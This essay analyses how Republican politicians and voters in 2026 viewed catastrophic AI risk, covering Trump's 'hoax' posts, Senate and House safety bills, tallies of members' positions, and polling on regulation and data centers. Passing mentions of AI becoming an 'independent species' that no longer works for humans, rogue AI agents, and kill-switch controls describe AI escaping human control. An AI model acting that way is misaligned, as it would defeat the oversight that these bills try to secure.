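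- The skeptics come mostly from the religious and populist right, and include Hawley, DeSantis and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah. They worry about workers, children, local communities and the power of a small elite. They want limits on things such as minors' use of chatbots and the building of data centers, though their proposals on jobs are vague.
- The techno-optimists, such as Sacks and Andreessen, expect AI to cure diseases and speed up growth, and they think any hesitation could hand the century to China. They are the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to the White House.
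- The middle includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. They favor business and dislike regulation, but they have some worries about technology. The magazine credits Cruz with a real attempt to balance the arguments, and suspects that the typical Republican lawmaker is here out of apathy or ignorance.

The skeptics' list of worries does not include catastrophe. The essay mentions that AI might help a lone psychopath build a weapon of mass destruction, but it does not connect that fear with any of the camps. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the conservative coalition Alliance for a Better Future, comes closest. He tells the magazine that even AI's builders "can't tell us where this is going", then turns to the harm AI is already doing to children, workers and communities. As a description of the right before September 2026, this supports the objection, because the Republicans most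 willing to restrain AI were mainly worried about harms other than catastrophe.

The magazine admits that the scheme doesn't explain every disagreement. Sacks wants to let American companies sell advanced chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank otherwise friendly to AI, opposes such sales. Skeptics and techno-optimists are also each divided over whether the government should own shares in AI companies.

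The middle camp decides what passes, and according to the magazine it usually sides with the techno-optimists while making small concessions to the skeptics. One is asking data centers to pay more for electricity. If fear of catastrophe were widespread among Republicans, some members of the middle camp should have been willing to support larger concessions.

### The warnings of September 2026

September 2026 is the best test so far, because for a few weeks the dispute was about catastrophe. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared the companies' products posed an existential risk. A senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at roughly 10 percent, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Amodei urged the industry to "pace the frontier",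 and Basu reported similar calls from the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

Amodei later wrote that he would be open to a pause if it was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but he thought that unlikely. Without such a pause, he wanted democracies to slow down under strong regulation and to hold China back with chip controls and tighter security at the labs.

Trump answered in a series of posts on Monday 14 September, calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and comparing it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He described efforts to limit AI as a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Stan's (2026) *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* reports the title he gave himself. The posts were a very clear elite cue. Because they directly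 addressed the claim about human extinction, a Republican who contradicted him was unlikely to be talking about copyright or age limits.

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly enforced, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Basu reports that his allies in venture capital saw the warnings as a cynical ploy by the dominant companies to lock in favorable rules. These complaints are hard to reconcile. If regulation would bankrupt the companies, their leaders had no commercial reason to ask for it, which makes their warnings more believable. Both complaints could be true if the leaders publicly asked for strong rules while expecting weak ones, though neither Trump nor his allies produced evidence of that.

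Johnson defended the president more calmly, telling reporters on 15 September that he meant only that people were not all going to be dead in ten years. Johnson noted that the election was 49 days away and suggested that such panic was familiar before elections. His defense left room for smaller dangers, and he had already said he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs to meet and agree on an approach to safety. But he rejected any moratorium because of China. The companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", he said in remarks quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Sacks similarly told the labs to slow themselves down. Unless there is very little to police, it is strange to rely on the companies to police themselves if their warnings were a ploy.

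Other Republicans disliked the companies and drew the same conclusion. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans in Congress who seemed to trust the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies, and who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Raw Story is a left-leaning site with little sympathy for them, but Massie's reply to Amodei suggests the attitude is real. The objection at the start of this section treats hostility to Big Tech as irrelevant to catastrophic risk, yet in September that hostility sometimes gave Republicans a reason not to believe in the danger.

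### The Republicans who disagreed with Trump

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) that they took the risks of AI seriously. The cable channel called this "an unusually broad break" with the president. The best-known remarks came from three senators, and some are stronger evidence than others.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina contradicted Trump. "It's not a hoax," he said, and he suggested that anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Tillis had sided with the industry in July 2025, when he cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, and he was now citing its own evidence. He therefore cannot have been using catastrophe as a new excuse to attack Big Tech. He was also retiring, so he did not have to worry about a primary.

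Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "the Terminator risk", meaning that AI systems might become something like "an independent species" that didn't share human values and would "no longer work for us". This is a fair summary of the argument about loss of control.

Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgment about voters. He may also think the danger is real, but the remark isn't evidence that he does.

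Two House members who usually stay close to Trump also disagreed with him. Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he did not see the concerns as a hoax. Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier", though that could apply to computer fraud as well as to catastrophe. Outside Congress, Mike Rogers, whom Amodei had persuaded, wanted a slowdown so that the government could catch up.

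More than a dozen Republicans is a small share of the well over 250 in Congress, and MS NOW's reporters may have looked for people willing to disagree. Disagreeing also carried little political risk, because nearly every state had held its primaries, the general election was seven weeks away, and AI was unpopular. Even so, the forecasters had imagined Republicans mocking the idea of an AI catastrophe, while these Republicans, who had little else in common, defended that idea against a president of their own party. This counts against the anti-"doomer" half of the uniform prediction, which lawsuits over chatbots could not test.

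The September remarks, together with earlier ones, show how loosely fear of catastrophe and distrust of the companies go together on the right.

| | Distrusts the AI companies | Willing to rely on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Takes catastrophe seriously | Bannon, Hawley | Tillis, Kennedy, Rogers |
| Doubts or dismisses it | Joe Allen, the Republicans who saw a money grab | Trump, Johnson |

Hawley is the hardest to place because he has mostly quoted other people's fears of extinction. Rogers relied on Amodei's warning, though he also wanted government to do more. Tillis and Kennedy were willing to leave much of the remedy to industry. Tillis wanted the companies to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves, and Congress could then write some of the results into law. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy proposed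 a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI that companies, not the government, would control. If an AI system really were acting like an independent species, this safeguard would depend on the company's willingness to use it.

### What came of it in Congress

The best prospect was the bill that Thune and Klobuchar were writing. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), she described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

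A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the commerce secretary might get the power to make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a duty of care (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Basu was still describing the narrower plan for testing and reporting on the same day, so the senators may not have settled on the stronger version. Even so, the Senate's Republican leader was negotiating over a danger that the president, also a Republican, was calling a hoax.

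By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz, who had joined them, said the parties did not yet agree on the bill and that his Commerce Committee could not vote on it until after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Preemption was probably one obstacle. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would oppose overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and the groups that signed the 16 September letter also wanted states to keep the right to go further.

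Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September asking for a vote on their bill. They argued that rogue AI agents had removed any remaining doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", nearly the opposite of Johnson's position. Hawley described the bill more gently to reporters, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". He had earlier called the bill "pretty modest" and emphasized national security in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. He may have called it modest to reassure colleagues, since the bill also asks officials to consider nationalizing AI companies.

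Other Republican leaders showed little urgency. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he saw no solution ready for a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch on 15 September, the day after Trump's posts. Kennedy planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senators expected none of the pending AI safety bills to advance, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

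Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass an AI safety bill in the Senate around the end of September, but a Republican objected and blocked it. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, so Republicans were not obstructing everything he proposed.

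In the week of Trump's posts, the House passed an AI bill about the cost of electricity for data centers, then recessed until after the election. House Republicans addressed the complaint about power bills but not the one about human extinction, as one would expect from the American Conservative's essay.

The White House accord of 29 September took the place of legislation. Six AI companies signed it, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord gave Johnson the meeting he had asked for and Tillis an industry-led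 start, but it had none of the legal force Hawley wanted.

The administration has since become somewhat more demanding. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues remark in passing that a law requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If so, Trump's officials are treating advanced AI as more dangerous than his posts suggest. But a company's duty to cooperate still depends on its own goodwill and the administration's, and either could change without a vote.

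Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on advanced AI on 4 December, and neither Thune's nor Hawley's was among them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The most useful difference between the September and December bills is who could stop a dangerous model, because it shows how far each bill's sponsors trust the companies.

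| Bill | Republicans involved | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar | Thune, Cruz | The government, in the September draft |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Hawley, Blackburn | Nobody, if the developer had cooperated with testing |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Kennedy | The company |
| Lieu–Moran kill switch bill | Nathaniel Moran | The company, or the Department of Homeland Security |
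| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Celeste Maloy | The commerce secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | None formally | The government |
| MONITOR Act | None | The government, which would have to approve each release |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Most of this would take 18 months to come into force, a long time by the standards of 2026. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, worked on the draft with two Democrats. Her involvement is hard to explain as just a populist wish to punish Big Tech, because limiting the pace of AI research would do very little for voters angry about chatbots or electricity bills.

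Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. He had raised catastrophic risk before the September warnings, so he probably still believes the risk is real. He may have been willing to regulate it only if companies got a single national standard in return, which the revised bill no longer offers.

Moran, a Texas Republican, is also helping found a House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. In an opinion piece for Transformer, he argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. His kill switch bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, goes further than Kennedy's because it would let Homeland Security order a shutdown against the company's wishes.

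## Where members of Congress stand, by party

Hawley, Kennedy, Moran and the other Republicans who want limits on AI, or who contradicted Trump about its dangers, may speak for much of their party or for very few of its members, and the average prediction depends on which. Quotations aren't enough to tell, because reporters look for members who break with their party. During 2026, two news outlets and two LessWrong users tried to place members of Congress more systematically. They reached different conclusions, mostly because they measured different things.

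### Attitudes to AI in general

The clearest support for the average prediction comes from Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, who in June 2026 published a count of members' views on AI, based on a database of public statements and bills. She classified each member as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Members who sponsored bills for stronger safeguards usually counted as critical, and those who argued for deregulation to advance AI usually counted as positive. She then emailed every member to check her labels. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and she changed some labels as a result.

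Mathur found enough material on 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents. (She gives the total as 256, one more than these figures add up to.) Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and less than 15 percent were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and less than 15 percent were positive. Those percentages give approximate numbers of members:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
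|---|---|---|
| Critical | about 80 | at most 17 |
| Mixed | at least 34 | at least 19 |
| Positive | at most 20 | about 82 |

Fifteen percent of 118 is 17.7, so at most 17 Republicans were critics. Adding the 80 or so Democrats gives about 97 critics from the two parties, at most 18 percent of them Republican.

The same figures show how well party predicts position, which is what the forecasters worried about. If you guessed that every Democrat in the critical and positive rows was critical and every Republican was positive, you would be right about 162 of the 199 members, or 81 percent. Without knowing their party, you would be right only about half the time. By this measure, Congress had already sorted by party a good deal by June 2026, although roughly one in five of these members was still on the unexpected side.

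The labels are subjective, as Mathur says, and members' press offices influenced them. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their staff objected that "critical" was too simple for a member who also valued innovation. Without those changes, nearly 70 percent of Democrats would have counted as critical, and the Republican share of critics would have been at most 16 percent. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive. The published gap between the parties is therefore probably smaller than the gap in what members had said before she contacted them.

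The objections also suggest that Republicans had a clearer sense of their party's position. Democrats had reasons to hesitate, including how much the AI industry was spending on the elections, which Darrell West of the Brookings Institution mentioned to Mathur. Some Democrats also shared the Republican worry about falling behind China.

More than half of Congress is missing from the database because Mathur found too little to classify. Members who have said nothing about AI probably have weaker views on it than those who have, so each party as a whole may be less united than her figures suggest. It is hard to say whether including the silent members would narrow the gap between the parties, because a silent Republican may have no opinion, or may disagree with Trump and prefer not to mention it.

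The divide seems to be recent. In 2024 House leaders appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 supported its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of this cooperation had since "ground to a halt", and said Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term had set Congress back. Magaziner has an obvious reason to blame Trump, but Vince Fong, a California Republican who approves of Trump's approach, also called his leadership "critical". Their accounts fit the theory that members of Congress take cues from the president.

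Mathur heard the expected arguments from Republicans against government involvement. Tom McClintock of California wrote, "The less government is involved in this, the better." But none of the Republicans she talked to opposed all regulation, so even the members she counted as positive might accept some rules.

### Data centers and other subjects

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, published in September, gives a different picture. It rates every member of Congress from 1 (a skeptic of AI) to 5 (a promoter), based on votes, bills and public statements. It also scores them separately on regulation, data centers and energy, jobs and the economy, safety and privacy, and national security.

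Party predicted a member's position on only one of five issues, data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Republicans averaged 3.64 on that issue and Democrats 1.97. Newsweek describes the averages on the other four as close. On national security, Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. Both averages are well above the midpoint, so the wish to compete with China is not confined to Republicans.

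The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mathur's single label includes views on data centers. One of her examples of a positive Republican is Senator Mike Lee of Utah, who had argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure. On Newsweek's scorecard, that is mainly a position on data centers and energy. Lee also supports some regulation of AI companies, since he cosponsors the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. If many members resemble Lee, disagreement about building data centers could explain part of the gap Mathur found.

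It probably can't explain all of it. Several Republicans told her they wanted lighter regulation than Democrats did, and the White House had been urging them in that direction for more than a year. Newsweek's finding that the parties are close on regulation is therefore surprising. It may result from using voting records, which understate the disagreement when taken at face value. Congress has held few separate votes on AI, and several were almost unanimous. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which forbids publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the state-law moratorium would also make the parties look close, although most Republicans had not opposed the measure until it was certain to fail.

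Some of the individual scores are plausible. Newsweek gives Hawley a 2, almost the same as Blumenthal, his usual Democratic partner, and gives Bernie Sanders a 1.3. Roger Marshall, the Kansas Republican who supports local data center moratoriums, gets a 2.3. Jon Husted of Ohio is harder to place because he gets a 3.2, slightly on the booster side, but sponsored the bill to make technology companies pay for the power their data centers need. Newsweek's later analysis of defeated incumbents counts him as a booster without qualification. That analysis also incorrectly gives two senators out of five as "60 percent."

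The scorecard is least informative about catastrophic risk because it combines safety and privacy in one score. A senator who worries about children's data could score the same as one who worries about human extinction, so the parties could have similar scores and still disagree entirely about extinction.

### Fear of catastrophe

Zephaniah Roe asked about extinction separately in *What Washington Says About AGI*, published on LessWrong in January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Roe used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they feared for humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. Roe compared these scores with ratings of members' ideology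 from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

Few members took AGI seriously, and those who did were no more likely to come from one party than the other. Roe thought the scores for fear of extinction looked "mostly like noise", except that most of the highest-scoring members were Democrats. The most conservative members were also more likely than the most progressive to talk about AI only in terms of China.

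Roe names 21 members who take AGI seriously and gives a short verdict on each. The list includes ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders, an independent. The verdicts differ by party.

| Concerned about AI safety? | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Partly or possibly | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No, or not clearly | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Republicans and Democrats on this list expect equally powerful AI but draw different conclusions. According to Roe, five of the six Republicans in the last row worry only about losing a race with China. One is Brett Guthrie, who put the state-law moratorium into the House budget bill. Another, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said that if China got ahead, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". These Republicans seem to have concluded that the country should hurry to develop AI, although safety advocates sometimes assume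 that politicians would want to slow it down if they understood how capable it could become.

The list is short, though, so a few changes would alter the pattern. Three of the nine Democrats in the first two rows have technical training or are getting it. Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia has been studying for a master's in machine learning. Part of the difference between the parties may come from who happened to study computing. Roe also admits to judging Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, on very few statements.

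Hawley is one of the two Republicans in the top row. Roe quotes his speech on transhumanism, which attacked a technological elite, but his testing bill would have been much better evidence that he fears a loss of control. Jay Obernolte, who introduced a bill on catastrophic risk six months later, is not on the list.

Roe thought the members on each wing might be more worried about AI than the moderates. If so, populists of the left and right would share a concern that would not show up in party averages. But a LessWrong commenter replied that Congress has few moderates and few members who fear AI, so Roe's chart would show hardly any worried moderates even if ideology made no difference. Roe still suspected the pattern was real but agreed the evidence was not strong.

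Roe also left out 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, because Claude could not find substantial quotations from them. Roe checked some of the remaining scores and found them reasonable, but warned that a language model's scores are noisy and that politicians change their minds.

Many more members had spoken by 19 November, when Amram (2026) published a newer count in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* Amram graded members of the next Congress on their statements about existential risk. Forty-two senators and 120 House members received an A or a B, meaning they had taken catastrophic risk seriously in public. Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade, but checked House members' grades less thoroughly.

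These totals don't show how many of the members are Republicans. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Because Vance can break ties, they need at least 51 seats to control the Senate, so all 42 senators could in principle be Democrats or independents who sit with them, and so could all 120 House members.

The 42 senators probably include at least a few Republicans. Kennedy and Hawley, who will still be in office, have spoken about the danger. So has Cruz, who wrote in September that he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", as Gold reported. If those three were the only ones, Republicans would make up 7 percent of the group. They would need about 20 senators to roughly match their share of seats. Nothing in the public record suggests that so many Republican senators have made such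 statements. Thom Tillis, who contradicted Trump most directly, is retiring and won't be in the next Congress.

The more than tenfold increase from Roe's list to Amram's totals ten months later doesn't show that concern in Congress grew that much. Roe's list includes only members who take AGI seriously, whereas a member could earn a B from Amram with fairly mild remarks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, got a B, while Chris Van Hollen, who had said that advanced models already "pose risks for all of humanity", got an A. Amram also graded newly elected members, who weren't in Congress when Roe did the research.

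Even so, some of the increase is probably real. The September warnings from AI company employees came between the two counts and gave members a reason to take a public position. The warnings may have moved Republicans as well as Democrats, which would make Roe's party comparison out of date. But Trump called the danger a hoax that same month, so Republicans had more reason than Democrats to keep quiet.

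Both counts rely on members' public statements. A reader of Roe's post who works in policy warned that some of the politicians who describe a problem most articulately vote against every bill to address it. Any bill has flaws that can justify a no vote.

### Who has sponsored AI safety bills

Sponsoring a bill at least commits a member to a particular remedy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* describes an early example led by Mitt Romney, the Utah Republican who left the Senate in January 2025. It was the first detailed bill to deal only with the extreme risks of the most advanced models. Romney introduced it with the Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas (not Nathaniel Moran of Texas), the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and Angus King, an independent from Maine.

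The table counts lead sponsors as well as cosponsors of Romney's bill and Hawley's two best-known ones.

| Bill | Main purpose | Republicans | Democrats and independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney's bill | Extreme risks from advanced models | 2 | 3 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory testing | 2 | 1 |
| GUARD Act | Protecting minors from chatbots | 5 | 9 |
| Total | | 9 | 13 |

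Some senators appear more than once. On the two bills about catastrophic risk, each party has four names, whereas Republicans were at most 18 percent of AI's critics in Mathur's figures.

Most of this balance comes from how members write bills. A senator who wants a bill to pass usually looks for a partner in the other party before introducing it, so a bill with few supporters often has similar numbers from each. House members such as Nathaniel Moran and Celeste Maloy have also worked with partners in the other party. These pairs show that a safety advocate can find a Republican partner, but not that Republicans and Democrats are equally likely to support AI safety bills.

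The totals are also small. As of June 2026, Hawley's testing bill had the support of two of the Senate's 53 Republicans and one of its 47 Democrats and independents. If the parties had simply divided over AI safety, dozens of Democrats should have wanted to cosponsor it. They may have preferred their own bills or been reluctant to help Hawley. Either way, a Democrat whom Mathur would call critical of AI has not necessarily supported a strict safety law.

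The parties divide more clearly over the most drastic proposals. Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as a plan by leading progressives, who also wanted a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders and Democrats also introduced the bills for a data center moratorium. Among Republican senators, Hawley came closest to either proposal when he later called for a moratorium.

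Party pressure is probably one reason the revised FRONTIER Act had no formal Republican sponsor. Limiting state AI regulation is "toxic" among many Democrats, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. Lori Trahan, who turned against such limits after the midterms, was planning to run for a Democratic leadership post.

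## Republican voters and the 2026 midterms

By mid-2026, a member of Congress's party was already a fairly good guide to their views on AI. If voters follow their politicians, Republican voters should gradually come to want less regulation. There was little sign of that by the November elections. Most Republicans told pollsters that the government should do more to regulate AI and that they did not want a data center near their homes. Both views were more common among Democrats, though, and most Republicans who objected to data centers still voted Republican.

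### Concern about AI in general

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said it did, according to the center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The survey covered 5,023 adults, according to the survey company SSRS.

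The two parties' equal concern about AI was new. IP CloseUp's *GOP and Dem Voters are Equally Concerned About A.I* (2026) quotes Pew as noting that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Democrats had been more likely to feel excited, or equally excited and concerned. So the gap closed because Democrats became as concerned as Republicans, during the first months of a Republican administration that was promoting AI.

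Pew's result shows that Republicans had not become relaxed about AI. People often cite it as evidence that AI has escaped partisanship, but the tie between the parties may be temporary. If Democrats kept growing more worried under Trump and Republicans did not, the parties would tie before dividing as the forecasters expected.

The parties have moved apart on one narrower question, how concerned people are about AI's effect on the environment. AP-NORC (2025), a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center NORC, put the question to 3,154 adults in September 2025. The parties differed by 13 points, less than for any other industry in the survey, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, published by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy institute. AP-NORC asked the question again in a July 2026 survey of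 3,424 adults. About two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned, up from about half, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans, as Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. The gap had roughly doubled in ten months, and most of the change was among Democrats.

This is the clearest measurement of sorting among voters, because the same organizations asked about the same thing twice. But the parties already disagreed about the environment. In the same 2026 poll, 92 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans believed that climate change was happening (Labow 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). Democrats may have come to see AI as another polluter, which would tell us little about how either party will come to see a loss of control over AI.

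Opinion on AI also varies with how often people use it, not just with party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July 2026. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 29 percent of those who had used it many times or almost every day. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that this difference remained after accounting for party, age, education and several other traits. If heavy use spreads equally through both parties, it could soften opinion in both.

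### Regulation

Pew also wrote in its headline that the parties' "views on regulation differ", which is easy to misread. In a separate survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, Pew had asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-four percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. About a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 54 percent of Democrats.

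Neither result means that Republicans wanted less regulation. Trump had been in office for two months, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party. Republicans who expected Trump to share their view would have given the same answer whether they wanted strict rules or none. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* reports that people in both parties were more worried that the government would regulate chatbots too little than too much.

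Two polls from 2026 measured views on the amount of regulation more directly. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of independents and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Only 8 percent of all respondents thought it had done too much. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 74 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. Overall, 66 percent wanted more, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive project with an interest in showing that regulation is popular, but its figure for Republicans is close to Annenberg's.

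Between those polls, AI company employees warned of extinction and Trump called the danger a hoax. The party gap was 22 points in the earlier poll and 13 in the later one. This doesn't show that the parties moved closer, because the pollsters asked different questions and Annenberg's margin of error for Republicans alone would be several points. Republican support for regulation had not collapsed within a few weeks of Trump's posts, though a small shift toward his position could easily go undetected in these polls.

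The effect of Trump's posts is also hard to isolate, because the employees' warnings were pushing opinion the other way at the same time. The warnings may have frightened about as many Republicans as the president reassured. Separating the two effects would require an experiment like Levendusky's.

Republicans who want "more regulation" may also have different harms in mind. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, and people expected AI to do the most harm to privacy, children's safety online, and jobs. Medical research was the only area where they expected more good than harm. People who expected AI to hurt the United States in its competition with China outnumbered those who expected it to help by 38 points, even though Republican leaders rely on China more than on any other argument.

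### Losing control of AI

The most relevant recent question about catastrophic risk comes from a September 2026 AP-NORC poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in 10 adults thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. If about 40 percent of adults are Republicans or lean Republican, at least around half of that group must have agreed, even if everyone else did too, and the real share is almost certainly higher.

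In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Both results conflict with the idea that Republican voters dismiss AI doomers. But hardly anyone would tell a pollster that humans should lose control of AI, and respondents did not have to give anything up to support human control. An equal share wanted the government to protect American workers. Monmouth's 2023 question about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race was harder to agree with casually, and Republicans were then more worried than Democrats. Repeating that question would be a much better test of whether three years of partisan argument have changed voters' views.

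### Data centers near home

Opinion on data centers shifted faster than opinion on any other AI issue. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July. Most opponents felt strongly, and only 14 percent of the public was in favor. Gallup found in May that seven in 10 Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, Newsweek reported.

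Several other pollsters asked similar questions and broke down the answers by party. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) gives ranges for April. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by four survey researchers, reports a University of Massachusetts poll of 1,000 adults. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a poll that compared 2024 Harris and Trump voters. Public First, the research firm and not the super PAC network of the same name, conducted it for Politico.

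| Poll | Date in 2026 | Democrats opposed (%) | Republicans opposed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | April | 73–76 | 53–55 | about 20 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| Politico/Public First | July | 53 | 33 | 20 |
| University of Massachusetts | August | 76 | 52 | 24 |

Public First asked about development within three miles of people's homes. Its figures for both groups are about 20 points below the others, probably because of the wording or the choice of answers. In the other three polls, a small majority of Republicans was opposed. The gaps vary without a clear trend, though the Examiner reported that opposition had grown faster among Democrats, the same pattern as in the AP-NORC question on the environment.

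Some of this Republican opposition is only local. In Change Research's April polling, just over half of Republican voters opposed data centers locally, but between 47 and 52 percent supported building them nationally, compared with only about a quarter of Democrats. Many Republicans seem to have agreed with Trump that the country needs data centers but wanted them built elsewhere. However, in AP-NORC's July poll, most Republicans, like most Democrats, supported limiting the number of new data centers.

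Data centers are also the best test of whether Republican voters follow Trump, because he was so blunt about them. In August he posted that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Republican opposition was 54 percent in Annenberg's survey before the post and 52 percent in the Massachusetts poll that month. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans who voted in November told exit pollsters they would oppose a new data center in their area. Trump may have kept Republican opposition from rising further, but he did not persuade most of his voters to accept data centers.

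Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described Trump as perhaps the only national politician to say positive things about data centers, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found candidates in both parties running advertisements against them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced in 2025 that his state would be a global hub for Google's data centers, but the next year he made it the second state to pause data center construction. According to PBS News, he said the companies had not worked with state or local governments and had "basically dug their own graves". Under Levendusky's theory, such mixed cues should have slowed sorting among Republican voters.

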